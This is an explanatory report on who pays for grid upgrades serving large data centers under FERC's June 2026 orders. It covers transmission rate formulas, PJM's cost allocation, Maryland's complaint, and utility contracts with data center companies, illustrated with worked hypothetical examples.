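# Who pays for grid upgrades under FERC's June 2026 data center orders

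## How transmission costs reach electricity bills

On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power rates in the United States, told six regional grid operators to defend or change their rules for serving data centers and other very large power users. Part of the dispute is about who pays when the high-voltage grid needs a new line or a larger transformer to serve such a user. FERC wants the utility or supplier behind each data center to guarantee payment for the transmission service it requests, even if the data center uses less power than planned or never opens. FERC has not changed the existing rules for dividing the cost of upgrades, under which all transmission customers in an area share most of the cost.

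The guarantees are not yet in force, because FERC's findings are preliminary and have not shifted any costs. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) is addressed to PJM, the grid operator for Washington, DC, and 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey. The order states that its finding was "not intended to alter or call into question existing regional cost allocation methods". The amount a household pays toward a data center's upgrades therefore still depends on pricing rules that are mostly decades old.

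### Who regulates, who builds and who buys

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divided electricity regulation between the federal government and the states. FERC oversees transmission in interstate commerce and wholesale sales, meaning sales of power for resale. State utility commissions oversee retail sales to homes and businesses, the local distribution wires, and the planning of power plants.

A transmission owner is the utility that owns the high-voltage lines in an area and earns a regulated return on them. In much of the country, transmission owners have turned over operation of their lines to a grid operator, a regional body that also runs the power market across many utilities. FERC regulates six grid operators: PJM, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), ISO New England and the New York Independent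 System Operator (NYISO). Within a grid operator's region, each transmission owner's territory is usually a pricing zone with its own transmission rate.

A data center seldom buys transmission service directly. Under FERC's rules, the buyer is the "eligible customer", usually the utility or competing supplier that sells the data center its power. PJM's definition also includes a retail customer, but only if a state requires the transmission owner to offer it separate transmission service or the owner does so voluntarily. FERC can set what the supplier owes for using the grid, but it generally cannot decide how the supplier divides that cost between the data center and its other customers.

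### Two steps to a household bill

The cost of a transmission line reaches household bills in two steps. FERC first approves how much the line's owner may collect each year and how wholesale customers share that cost. The state commission then sets retail rates that recover each supplier's share, and decides how much homes, shops, factories and data centers each pay. *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 1* (Kershaw, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a history from the consultancy Grid Strategies, stresses that states have wide freedom to divide the cost among retail customers but almost none to change the total. In *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a state may not "trap" FERC-approved costs by stopping a supplier from recovering them.

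In the Southeast and most of the West, which are outside the grid operators' regions, the first step largely does not apply. One utility there typically sells generation, transmission and distribution as a single product, and FERC has declined to regulate the transmission part of that sale, a choice the Supreme Court upheld in 2002. The June orders went only to grid operators and their transmission owners, so they concern places where both steps apply.

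Transmission is also only one part of a bill. Generation costs cover making the electricity, capacity costs are payments to power plants for being available when demand peaks, and distribution costs cover the local wires. New data centers can affect all of these, so a data center could pay for every line it needs and still raise its neighbors' bills by pushing up the price of power. Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues (2026) concede in the companion study, *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2*, that generation and capacity policies may involve more money than transmission in many regions. Those costs follow separate rules, which are not covered here.

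### Paying for what one causes

The Federal Power Act requires rates to be "just and reasonable". Courts have interpreted that phrase to include the principle of cost causation, which holds that whoever causes a cost should pay it. This principle is hard to apply on a shared network because a line that a utility builds for one customer soon carries power for others.

The leading case is *Illinois Commerce Commission v. FERC*, which the federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 2009. FERC had approved a PJM plan to spread the cost of new lines of 500 kilovolts and above across all of PJM's utilities in proportion to their sales. Illinois regulators objected that Midwestern utilities would pay for lines of little use to them. The court sent the plan back because FERC had not shown that those utilities would benefit enough to justify their share. The court reasoned that a utility that benefits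 from a new facility has helped to cause its cost, because the builder might have delayed or abandoned the project if it hadn't expected that utility to contribute.

In the passages that Kershaw and colleagues quote, the court said that FERC need not calculate benefits "to the last penny", and that it would accept benefits "at least roughly commensurate" with what each utility pays. FERC may choose among several forms of cost allocation that meet this standard. It cites the case in its June order to PJM, where it expresses concern about customers who "neither caused the need for nor benefit commensurately from" an upgrade. The principle does not settle how to treat a particular line. A data center company can cite the ruling to argue that a large new line strengthens the whole region, and a consumer advocate can cite it to answer that nobody would have built the line without the data center.

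### The rate and a worked example

The yearly sum that a transmission owner may collect is its revenue requirement. The standard formula is

R = O + (r × B) + D + T

where O is operating expense, B is the value of the invested capital less the depreciation already taken, r is the allowed rate of return, D is the year's depreciation and T is taxes. Transmission lines depreciate over some 40 to 50 years. Most owners recalculate R every year with a formula that FERC has approved in advance, so a new line generally starts to affect rates soon after it enters service.

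Dividing the revenue requirement by the zone's peak demand, P, gives the transmission rate:

rate = R / P

Each eligible customer pays the rate multiplied by its own demand at the time of the peak. The charge depends on peak demand because utilities build transmission to meet it. FERC accepts several ways of measuring peak demand, including the single highest hour of the year and the average of the twelve monthly peaks.

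In a hypothetical zone, the transmission owner has a revenue requirement of $800 million a year and the peak is 8,000 megawatts (MW), so the rate is $100,000 per MW per year. A new data center will draw 1,000 MW at the peak and needs upgrades that add $120 million a year in depreciation, taxes, upkeep and the owner's return. The construction cost would be several times larger. Under rolled-in pricing, the owner adds the $120 million to the common revenue requirement, bringing it to $920 million. Spreading that over 9,000 MW raises the rate to about $102,200. The data center's supplier pays about $102 million. The other customers, who still account for 8,000 MW, pay about $818 million, or $18 million a year more than before.

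If the upgrades cost only $60 million a year, the total is $860 million and the rate falls to about $95,600. The other customers then save about $36 million a year, because the newcomer pays more toward the old network than its own upgrades add to the total.

The dividing line follows from the formula. Write U for the yearly cost of the upgrades and L for the new demand. The rate falls only if (R + U) / (P + L) is less than R / P, which simplifies to

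U / L < R / P

Rolling an upgrade's cost into the shared transmission rate helps other customers only when the upgrade costs less per MW of new demand than the existing rate. In this zone, the break-even cost is $100 million a year.

Meyer and colleagues argue that new demand need not raise other customers' rates and can lower them. Rates fall when serving the new demand adds less cost per unit than the existing rate, which depends largely on where a data center locates. A site with spare transmission capacity nearby may need few upgrades. Where large upgrades are unavoidable, it is harder to keep the added cost below the existing rate, because that rate reflects equipment bought long ago and partly written off, while the upgrades are bought at today's prices. Meyer and colleagues report that the unit cost of power transformers has risen 77 percent since 2019.

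For simplicity, the example assumes that the data center draws its full 1,000 MW from the start and that all the upgrades are local, so their cost stays in one zone. Grid operators divide the cost of many larger regional lines among several zones.

### Direct assignment and the "higher of" policy

The alternative to rolling in is direct assignment, which charges an upgrade's cost to the customer who made it necessary. FERC has long resisted direct assignment for facilities that form part of the shared grid. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative (2026), at Harvard Law School, traces the reasoning in a filing with the agency. FERC held in 1993 that an addition to the grid, even one caused by a single customer, expands a system that all users share and benefit from. FERC makes a large exception for power plants, which must pay for upgrades that nobody would need "but for" their connection.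 The initiative finds that exception hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the rule.

Since the early 1990s, FERC has applied a compromise called the "higher of" policy to customers who take transmission service. A transmission owner may charge either the average rate, with the expansion rolled in, or the incremental cost of the expansion, whichever is higher, but not both. FERC developed this policy in a 1992 case about Pennsylvania Electric Company, which wanted to carry power from a 60 MW generator to a neighboring utility. The company proposed to collect its average rate plus the savings it would lose by giving up room on its lines. FERC refused because the company would be "charging twice for the same transmission capacity". In its 1994 Transmission Pricing Policy Statement, FERC made the choice between the two rates general policy and forbade adding them together "for the same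 service over the same facilities".

The methods give these yearly payments in the invented zone, in millions of dollars. The other customers paid $800 million a year before the data center arrived.

| Pricing method | $120M upgrade: data center's supplier | $120M upgrade: other customers | $60M upgrade: data center's supplier | $60M upgrade: other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled-in pricing | 102.2 | 817.8 | 95.6 | 764.4 |
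| Direct assignment alone | 120.0 | 800.0 | 60.0 | 800.0 |
| Higher of the two | 120.0 | 800.0 | 95.6 | 764.4 |
| Both charges together | 208.9 | 711.1 | 148.9 | 711.1 |

The "higher of" policy gives existing customers the better of the first two results in each case. They never pay more than before, and they share the gain when the upgrade is cheap. Direct assignment alone protects them from the expensive upgrade, but they lose the $36 million saving from the cheap one because the data center's supplier pays nothing toward the existing network. The last row shows the effect of charging both and leaving the upgrade out of the common rate. Existing customers would end up $89 million a year better off than if the data center had not connected. FERC objected because it regarded that gain as a subsidy from new customers to old ones. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative replies that FERC wrote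 the ban on charging both to stop utilities from overcharging rival power sellers, whereas a data center is a customer utilities want. FERC also makes an exception for power plants, letting grid operators charge a plant both for its upgrades and for transmission service if it receives defined rights to the new capacity.

Transmission owners rarely charge the higher, incremental rate, though it could protect existing customers from paying for expensive upgrades. FERC permits that rate but doesn't require it, and owners recover their costs either way. The average rate already has FERC's approval, while an incremental rate requires both a separate filing with detailed cost evidence and a study of what the grid would have needed without the customer. Meyer and colleagues point out that the study's results can vary widely with the modeling assumptions, and that engineers may have to start again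 if a nearby project withdraws. Similar methods for power plants have contributed to years of delay.

Kershaw and colleagues found only a few examples of incremental rates for transmission service, apparently all outside the grid operators' regions. In 2020 FERC accepted one from NV Energy, the Nevada utility group, for a municipal utility with up to 30 MW of demand. That rate was around $10 per kilowatt per month, compared with an average rate of about $2.50, so rolling the upgrade's cost into the average rate would have left other customers paying most of it.

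A single year's figures can also mislead, because an upgrade's yearly cost falls as the equipment depreciates, while the standard rate keeps covering repairs, replacements and new lines. Concentric Energy Advisors, a consultancy, modeled this for WIRES, a transmission industry trade group, using a 200 MW customer and upgrades costing $1.16 million per MW. For about fifteen years, the customer's cumulative payments were higher under direct assignment alone than under the standard rate. After that they were lower, and WIRES called the widening gap a cost shift onto other customers. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative objected that the model runs for 30 years, while state-approved contracts and tariffs for data centers last between 8 years in Ohio and 20 in Florida. If a customer on the standard rate leaves in year ten, it has paid less than its upgrades cost, and other customers make up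 the difference. This is a risk rather than a certain loss, because nobody yet knows how long the new data centers will stay.

Even a strict federal rule would not determine what households pay. In the many zones with several suppliers, the wholesale rate sets how much each supplier owes. Where one utility serves the whole zone, it owes the entire revenue requirement under any of these methods. Its customers include both the data center and the households, and only the state commission can divide the cost between them.

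## How data center upgrades were charged up to 2025

PJM has the largest concentration of planned data centers, so it is the best example of how these pricing rules affect them. It expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts (GW) between 2024 and 2030 and attributes 30 GW of that to data centers. Its tariff, the FERC-approved rulebook for using the grid, has no study procedures written for large loads, so data centers go through procedures designed for other customers. Who pays for an upgrade depends on which procedure applies. All of the rules below were still in force when FERC issued its June 2026 orders.

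### Service requests and local planning

In its June order to PJM, FERC describes two ways to add demand. An eligible customer that wants new transmission service files a transmission service request with PJM. One that already takes network service, which lets a supplier use the whole grid to serve its customers, only has to notify PJM of the new demand and amend its agreement.

Requests for long-term firm service join the same queue as new power plants. PJM studies the queue in batches, in three phases that each include a decision point. The applicant must pay "100% of the costs of the minimum amount of Network Upgrades" that PJM would not have needed without the request. This is direct assignment, under the same "but for" test that FERC applies to power plants. PJM subtracts any benefits of the construction from the charge, which can't fall below zero. If several requests help to overload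 the same equipment, each applicant pays according to its contribution.

Demand added under an existing network agreement never enters that queue. The developer asks the local transmission owner to connect the site, and the owner studies the request under its own procedures. Any network upgrade the owner finds necessary becomes a Supplemental Project, PJM's name for a project a transmission owner plans for its own local system. The owner presents it at a PJM committee meeting, where other parties can comment. Before adding the project to the regional plan, PJM checks only that it will not make the wider grid less reliable (the "do no harm" test). The cost then goes into the owner's revenue requirement, and every transmission customer in the zone shares it through rolled-in pricing.

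Even when the engineering is identical, one buyer may therefore pay the full price of a new transformer, or everyone in the zone may pay for it through a slightly higher rate.

Most data centers go through local planning because they are retail customers. FERC describes local planning as covering both customers who buy complete service from their utility and those who choose a competing supplier under a state program. The utility or supplier usually has a network agreement already, so it does not need to file a new request. In the limited cases where a data center counts as an eligible customer and could file a request itself, it would have little reason to, because it would then face the whole cost of the upgrades.

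Growth has also moved data centers from a system that often billed them for their own connections to one that usually doesn't. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reported in its September 2025 policy brief *Connection Costs* that a typical new data center once needed less than 10 MW. Sites of that size connected to low-voltage distribution lines, which the states regulate, and utilities usually charged customers directly for any unusual connection. Sites of 100 to 400 MW are now widespread, and some developers want 1,000 MW or more. Customers of that size connect straight to the high-voltage grid, where the cost of equipment built for a single site goes into the federally regulated transmission rate with other transmission costs.

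Transmission owners have a financial reason to keep this arrangement. They earn a return on the capital they invest, so a data center that pays for its connection in advance reduces the owner's future profit. Some data centers do pay in advance, so the rules allow it. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that utilities described 6 of 130 data center connections in 2024 as paid for by the customer.

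### The formula for regional lines

Enough data centers in one area can strain lines far outside the local zone. PJM then adds a regional project to its Regional Transmission Expansion Plan and divides the cost among zones using a formula that depends mainly on voltage.

The formula classes the largest equipment as "Regional Facilities", mainly lines of 500 kilovolts (kV) and above and certain pairs of 345 kV circuits that run between the same two substations. PJM allocates half of their cost by each zone's peak demand and half by how much each zone is expected to use the new line. It does the same for lower-voltage equipment needed to support a new Regional Facility. For other lower-voltage reliability projects in the regional plan, PJM allocates the whole cost by expected use.

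The half based on peak demand is often called a "postage stamp" charge, because distance from the new line doesn't affect the price. PJM charges each zone in proportion to its peak demand in the 12 months ending on October 31. This half reflects FERC's view that all users benefit from additions to the shared grid.

PJM calculates the other half with the solution-based distribution factor method, or DFAX. Using a computer model of the grid that includes the new line, it simulates sending power from all the generators in PJM to each zone in turn and measures how much of that power crosses the line. The results give each zone's relative use of the line. PJM makes a preliminary allocation when it selects the project, then recalculates both halves annually from the year the line is due to enter service.

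A hypothetical project costing $100 million a year shows how the formula works. The data centers that prompted it are all in one zone.

| Zone | Share of PJM's peak demand | Share of modeled use | Pays if a Regional Facility ($M) | Pays if another lower-voltage project ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center zone | 20% | 60% | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Neighboring zone | 10% | 25% | 17.5 | 25.0 |
| All other zones | 70% | 15% | 42.5 | 15.0 |

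The neighboring zone pays $17.5 million or $25 million a year even if its own demand has not grown, because DFAX measures who will use a line once it is built, not who made it necessary. Customers in that zone who have always drawn power over the old lines will draw some of it over the new one, and DFAX counts that as a benefit to them.

FERC chose this approach knowingly. As PJM (2026) explains in its answer to a complaint by Maryland's consumer advocate, an older version of DFAX charged for a project based on the overload it was meant to fix. The zones whose demand was using the overloaded equipment at the time paid, which PJM describes as "causer pays". In 2012, while reconsidering the 500 kV plan that the Chicago appeals court had sent back, FERC found the older method unsuitable for such large lines.

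It gave three reasons. First, if several zones each brought a line closer to its limit, the zone whose added demand finally crossed the limit could bear the whole cost. Second, the method did not count the constraints that a large line relieves in places other than the one under study. Third, it fixed the shares at a single moment, though the equipment would last 40 years or more and the pattern of use would change. The transmission owners then proposed the half-and-half formula to comply with Order No. 1000, FERC's 2011 rule on regional planning, and FERC accepted it in 2013.

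The first of those reasons is still persuasive. If FERC assigned costs only to the demand that pushed a line over its limit, a data center that had used up the last spare capacity a year earlier would pay nothing toward the upgrade. PJM argues that returning to the older method could therefore defeat the purpose of making large loads pay. It adds that the annual recalculation already accounts for data centers, because more power flows toward their zone as they start operating, which raises the zone's share of the cost.

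That is true of the half based on modeled use, but the half based on peak demand responds much more weakly. The data center boom is concentrated in Dominion Energy's zone, mostly in Virginia, and forecasts cited in the Maryland complaint imply that the zone had about 15 percent of PJM's peak demand in 2025. Suppose a new 500 kV line served only Dominion's data centers, and the model assigned all of the line's use to Dominion. Customers in other zones would still pay about 85 percent of the half based on peak demand, or more than 40 percent of the line's total cost.

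### Costs that cross state lines

The best-known figure for the cost of Dominion's growth comes from Buckeye Power, which supplies rural electric cooperatives in Ohio. Buckeye told FERC in November 2025 that about 10 GW of demand growth in Dominion's zone, driven largely by data centers, had resulted in about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM, or about $1.2 million per megawatt of new demand. FERC cites the figure in its June order as a comment it received, but made no finding on the amount. Because the $12 billion is the total investment, it does not show how much customers in Ohio or any other state must pay, and Dominion's own customers will pay part of it through the formula.

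The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), a state agency that represents residential customers, has tried to measure what Maryland pays for data center upgrades. It first objected when PJM filed its cost allocation for an earlier set of projects, about $5 billion of new transmission. PJM planned these projects mainly to serve 7,500 MW of data center demand that Dominion forecast for 2027, most of it in Loudoun County, Virginia. FERC replied in 2024 that the office should challenge the cost allocation formula itself in a separate complaint. The office filed that complaint in May 2026.

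The complaint covers three rounds of regional planning, which PJM's board approved between December 2023 and February 2026. Their projects cost about $5.1 billion, $5.3 billion and $11.8 billion to build, or just over $22 billion in total. The office's consultants, Ron Nelson and Andy Eiden, calculated that PJM's formula assigns $2.0 billion of this to Maryland. The effect on bills is smaller in the early years because owners recover construction costs over decades. The consultants estimated that Maryland's customers would pay an extra $1.6 billion over ten years, with the average residential customer paying $345, or about $35 a year, and the average industrial customer paying $15,074. The increases would begin in 2029 and peak in 2033.

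About two-thirds of Maryland's $2.0 billion comes from DFAX, the calculation that is supposed to track benefits, and one-third from the charge based on peak demand. The DFAX result depends heavily on geography. Maryland borders Virginia, and power for Maryland's own customers will cross some of the new lines. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel considers the apparent benefit largely an artifact of the model, since forecasts show little demand growth in Maryland's zones. The Office also points out that DFAX detects overloaded lines and steady voltage problems but was not designed to capture short circuits or sudden disturbances, which data centers can also cause. FERC has acknowledged in other cases that the method may miss the beneficiaries of projects built to address those problems.

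Nobody disputes the formula's arithmetic, but it is harder to say how much of the $22 billion data centers caused. The complaint calls the spending "overwhelmingly driven" by them. PJM responds that it plans for growing demand, closing power plants and changing market conditions together, and does not attribute individual lines to particular kinds of customer. Reporting on the latest plan partly supports PJM's description. *PJM approves $11.8 billion transmission plan to serve growing load* (Jaffe, 2026) notes that $4.8 billion of the plan goes to Dominion, while other projects deal with delays to offshore wind farms in New Jersey and heavier power flows toward the east of the region. Maryland's $2.0 billion is therefore better described as its share of plans dominated by data center growth than as the cost of serving data centers alone. It is also a projection, and the annual recalculation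 will change it.

Whatever Maryland's share is, the state's regulators can only divide it among Maryland's customers. They cannot charge any of it to a data center in another state, as the Maryland congressional delegation complained to FERC. In contrast, the cost of a local project, called a Supplemental Project, stays in one zone. If that zone lies within a single state, the state's regulators can, at least in principle, direct the cost to the data center through retail rates.

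### How much has shifted

The only project-by-project count of local connections comes from Mike Jacobs, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists. He identified the projects needed only to connect data centers in presentations that utilities in seven PJM states gave to PJM's planning committee, then used their tracking numbers to trace their costs in the regional plan. For 2024 he found 130 projects costing $4.36 billion. Virginia had 60 of them, at $1.99 billion, and Ohio had 37, at $1.30 billion, which together made up three-quarters of the cost. A search of the years 2022 through 2024 turned up just over 150 projects costing about $5 billion, so most of the spending dated from 2024.

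Many of these connections cost between $25 million and $100 million each. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*, they often include transformers and other equipment on the data center's own property. The usual argument for sharing transmission costs is weak for such equipment, since other customers may never use it, and stronger for a new line that also serves the neighborhood.

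In a later count, Jacobs (2026), *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, gives totals for eight states of $4.6 billion in 2024 and $3.1 billion in 2025. This one-year drop of about a third is weak evidence of a trend, because a handful of large projects can move the total.

These sums, which Jacobs describes as costs passed on to customers, are the construction costs of approved projects. Owners will collect them over several decades, so customers did not pay $4.36 billion in 2024. The sums also include the part that the data centers' own suppliers pay through the shared transmission rate. In July 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which opposes the current rules, gave FERC an example in which a data center's local upgrades require $36 million in the first year. Other customers pay $15 million of that, or 42 percent, and the data center pays the rest.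 The example, from the office's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*, leaves out regional projects, so the office thinks it understates how much of the cost shifts to other customers.

The count does show how hard these costs are to trace. Utilities name a customer's project when they present it to PJM, but its cost then becomes part of a single revenue requirement. The Union of Concerned Scientists found no separate category for such connections in federal rate filings, and found one in state filings only where legislation required it. State regulators therefore usually receive a transmission total without the breakdown of which customers caused which costs, which they would need to charge the data centers.

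*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), written for the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative, argues that utilities compete to attract large technology companies and can fund discounts for them by spreading the costs across the prices the public pays. Utility Dive, a trade publication, quotes Martin and Peskoe's view that the "subjectivity and complexity of ratemaking" hides such transfers. Their argument helps explain why a utility might not press a data center to pay for its own connection, but it does not estimate the size of the transfer, and a utility that spreads costs may only be following the ordinary rule.

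### Evidence that growth can lower prices

Research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center in California, seems to point the other way. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a peer-reviewed 2025 article by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, compared price trends across states. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, average retail prices fell after inflation between 2019 and 2024 in the states where electricity use grew fastest, while prices generally rose in states where use shrank. A regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, confirmed the link, and growth in electricity use was among the most stable and statistically significant factors tested.

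This is probably because new customers help pay for a system that already exists, which is also the reasoning behind the break-even rule for transmission rates. Brattle, a consultancy that worked with the laboratory on a companion report about price trends, contributed to an update this year. Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) describes the key findings as largely in line with the previous year's.

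The result covers growth of every kind, from new factories to new houses, so it does not isolate the effect of data centers. It also concerns average prices for whole states. Large customers usually pay less per unit than households do, so the average can fall when they buy a larger share of the power, even if no household pays less. There can also be a large transfer in one zone when the state average is low. Wiser (2025), in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, does not claim that the pattern will last, and summarizes the effect of data centers on prices by saying "it could go either way".

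These findings are compatible with the counts from PJM. Jacobs added up what utilities spend to connect data centers, while the Berkeley researchers looked at average prices, which also reflect what new customers pay. Connections can add billions of dollars to shared costs in a state where prices still fall, provided that the new customers pay in more than they add to those costs. A comparison of states cannot show whether they do so in the parts of Virginia and Ohio where building is heaviest.

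The figures also cover different places and different kinds of cost. The Berkeley data cover the whole retail price, including power plants, fuel and local wires, whereas the PJM counts cover only transmission in the region with the most data centers. In January 2026, PJM's independent market monitor reported that data center demand had raised the cost of PJM's latest capacity auction by more than $6.5 billion, and of the last three auctions by over $23 billion. Those sums are payments to power plants. Adding them to construction budgets for transmission lines would mix money due within a year or so with money that customers will repay over decades.

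Timing may matter most, because the Berkeley comparison stops in 2024, the year utilities in PJM approved most of the local connections that Jacobs found. Few of those projects could have affected customers' bills by then, and the regional lines in Maryland's complaint don't start raising bills there until 2029. The years when growth coincided with falling prices came mostly before the spending now in dispute.

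## FERC's decisions on single contracts and sites, 2024 to June 2026

Before June 2026, FERC dealt with data center costs one case at a time. Many cases involved contracts in which a data center company guaranteed a utility a minimum amount of money. FERC accepted these contracts without deciding who should pay for grid upgrades. Data centers built beside power plants may draw little power from the grid, and for these FERC went further, ordering PJM to create new kinds of transmission service.

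### AES Ohio and PECO

The contracts address a risk of rolled-in pricing. If a transmission owner builds upgrades for a data center that never opens, the data center's supplier has no demand to be charged for, and everyone else in the zone covers the cost.

AES Ohio, formally Dayton Power and Light, brought FERC an early example in October 2024. Amazon was planning a data center in Jefferson Township, Ohio. The site's demand would grow from 65 MW at opening in September 2026 to 480 MW within a year, and to 1,500 MW by January 2031. Utility Dive reported that AES Ohio expected its share of the first phase to cost $22.8 million. The utility intended to include that cost in its transmission rate, and expected Amazon's transmission charges to at least cover it. Amazon agreed to pay the upgrade costs itself if the data center did not open, closed within ten years or failed to maintain a minimum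 load. That minimum started at 45.5 MW and rose to 336 MW, 70 percent of the forecast at each stage.

The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers, protested that the wording was too vague. It wanted the contract to state that AES Ohio would collect the upgrade costs only from Amazon, whether or not the data center reached its minimum load. FERC accepted the contract in December 2024 and declined to rule on that point. According to the American Public Power Association, FERC reasoned that the contract only recorded AES Ohio's intention to seek rolled-in pricing in a later filing, which the advocate could oppose. FERC also noted the clauses that made Amazon responsible for all project costs if the data center fell short of its minimum load.

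Commissioner Mark Christie voted for the contract solely because both parties clearly intended Amazon to pay. In a statement published by FERC (2024), he wrote that this principle should apply "regardless of the rate treatment". He also questioned whether the precedents AES Ohio relied on supported rolled-in pricing for these upgrades.

The $22.8 million was a small sum for a 480 MW site, at about $48,000 per MW. Buckeye Power estimated $1.2 million per MW for the growth in Dominion's zone, though the two figures differ in scope because AES Ohio counted only its own work for one phase and Buckeye counted investment across PJM. A data center with upgrades as cheap as AES Ohio's would probably lower other customers' rates even with rolled-in pricing, provided that it opened and stayed.

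In November 2025, FERC accepted a contract between Amazon and PECO, the Philadelphia utility owned by Exelon, for a data center in Falls Township, Pennsylvania. Amazon guaranteed an expected contribution to PECO's revenue requirement, rather than the cost of the upgrades as in Ohio. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to examine how the data center would affect reliability and the cost of energy and capacity. Utility Dive reported that FERC considered those issues outside the scope of the case and said its approval would set no precedent for other contracts.

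### A Commonwealth Edison contract, term by term

Exelon also owns Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois. ComEd signed similar contracts, which it calls transmission security agreements, with eight customers. FERC accepted three of the contracts in February 2026 and five in March. According to Utility Dive, the customers include the data center operators Equinix and QTS and several developers. In T&D World's *ComEd Announces New Transmission Security Agreements* (2026), ComEd put the expected new demand at more than 6.5 GW and said the contracts would spare existing customers more than $2 billion in transmission charges over ten years.

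FERC's *Order Accepting Transmission Security Agreement* (2026) describes the terms of one of the contracts, which covers a campus that Aligned Data Centers is building in Coal City, Illinois.

**Committed revenue.** Aligned guarantees a minimum yearly contribution to ComEd's transmission revenue requirement. The calculation starts from a schedule of how much power the campus will use as it grows. It takes 80 percent of that scheduled demand, works out what a supplier would pay for it at the transmission rates in force that year, and then takes 80 percent of the result:

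guarantee = 0.8 × (rate × 0.8 × scheduled demand) = 0.64 × rate × scheduled demand

In the hypothetical zone with a transmission rate of $100,000 per MW per year, a data center scheduled to use 1,000 MW would normally generate $100 million a year in transmission charges. Its guarantee would be $64 million.

**Payments for a shortfall.** Each year after the campus opens, ComEd compares the guarantee with the transmission charges that Aligned or its supplier owed. If the charges were lower, Aligned pays the difference, up to a cap. If the 1,000 MW data center used only 500 MW, its supplier would owe $50 million in transmission charges and the data center company would pay another $14 million. At 700 MW, the charges would be $70 million and the company would pay nothing more. Demand can therefore fall 36 percent below the schedule before any shortfall payment is due.

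**Termination fee.** Aligned owes a fee if it ends the contract for its own convenience or because it expects to close the campus early. A schedule in the contract sets the fee according to the year in which the contract ends. If Aligned gives up only part of its scheduled capacity after the power is on, it pays a proportionate part of the fee.

**Financial security.** Aligned must provide an irrevocable letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay ComEd if Aligned does not. The letter must last as long as the contract, and Aligned pays the bank's fees. If the bank declines to renew it and Aligned finds no replacement, ComEd can draw the full remaining amount and hold it as cash. Aligned does not have to top up the letter after ComEd draws on it, which limits the protection.

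**Length and security.** FERC's order does not specify the number of years or the size of the letter of credit. According to a ComEd fact sheet, the company's general policy for projects above 50 MW is a ten-year "take-or-pay" commitment, under which the customer pays for the agreed minimum whether or not it uses the service. *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes the security required under such contracts as significant and the initial term as often ten years.

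ComEd told FERC that it would credit shortfall payments and termination fees against its revenue requirement. The money would lower the shared transmission rate instead of adding to ComEd's profit.

In return, as long as the campus keeps to its schedule, ComEd promises to argue to state and federal regulators that it should recover the cost of Aligned's transmission facilities through the shared rate, an approach called rolled-in pricing. The regulators may disagree.

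### Chang's objection

Commissioner Judy Chang voted for the PECO and ComEd contracts but doubted that they protected other customers enough. In *Commissioner Chang's Concurrence*, her statement on the PECO case, she wrote that Amazon's guarantee was "not tethered to the potential cost of network upgrades". The amount depends on the size of the data center and the transmission rate. Two data centers of equal size in the same zone would therefore guarantee roughly the same sum, even if one needed a new substation and the other a hundred miles of new line.

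Chang suggested using the "higher of" policy, which a utility can apply only if it knows what the upgrades cost. The Aligned contract does not identify specific upgrades, and Chang noted that nobody had done the calculation.

She illustrated the danger with a simplified example in a statement that FERC published with the Aligned decision. In the example, a 600 MW data center guarantees payment for 75 percent of its expected size, or 450 MW. If it uses no more than that, other customers' rates fall if its upgrades are cheap but rise if they cost more than about $200 million.

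ComEd had estimated that 6,700 MW of new demand would require $950 million of upgrades and that other customers' rates would fall. Chang replied that ComEd had not explained how it reached the cost figure, which was preliminary, and that its analysis might omit more than $20 million a year in depreciation and substantial upkeep costs. ComEd had also assumed that the data centers would pay for all the service they had requested, but the contracts require them to pay only the minimum.

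Chang's example allows a rough test of ComEd's claim. The $200 million threshold works out at about $440,000 of construction for each MW guaranteed. If all of ComEd's contracts used Aligned's formula, 6,700 MW of scheduled demand would produce guaranteed payments equivalent to about 4,300 MW at the full rate. The $950 million ComEd expects the upgrades to cost would then be about $220,000 per MW, or half the threshold. The upgrades could therefore cost about twice that much before other customers' rates rose, even if every data center paid only its minimum. ComEd's estimate supports the contracts if it is roughly right, but Chang objects that nothing in them limits the loss to other customers if it is badly wrong.

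Contract length is a harder problem. Chang compared obligations of perhaps 8 to 10 years with equipment that customers pay for over about 40. If an upgrade depreciates evenly over 40 years, three-quarters of its original cost would still be in the shared rate when a ten-year contract ended. If the data center then left and no other customer used the capacity, the remaining customers would pay for the rest. A ten-year guarantee would prevent this only if the data center's payments exceeded the upgrade's costs during those years by enough to cover the remaining costs.

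Microsoft, which operates data centers, has also criticized this formula. In a case before the Illinois Commerce Commission, the state's utility regulator, it argued that ComEd should not base minimum payments on the revenue ComEd expects. According to a passage that Chang cites, Microsoft wanted a rate designed to protect other customers from costs that ComEd had actually incurred. If upgrades are cheap, a guarantee based on expected revenue can commit a data center to pay far more than it costs to connect. Microsoft and Chang have opposite interests in the amount, but both object that the formula isn't tied to upgrade costs.

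### Why FERC accepted the contracts anyway

FERC based its decision on the Mobile-Sierra doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases. The doctrine requires FERC to presume that a contract is just and reasonable if sophisticated parties negotiated its individual terms freely and at arm's length. Evidence that the contract seriously harms the public interest can overcome the presumption. In the Aligned case, FERC found that the contract qualified for this presumption and accepted it. Chang stressed that FERC had not independently assessed whether the terms were reasonable.

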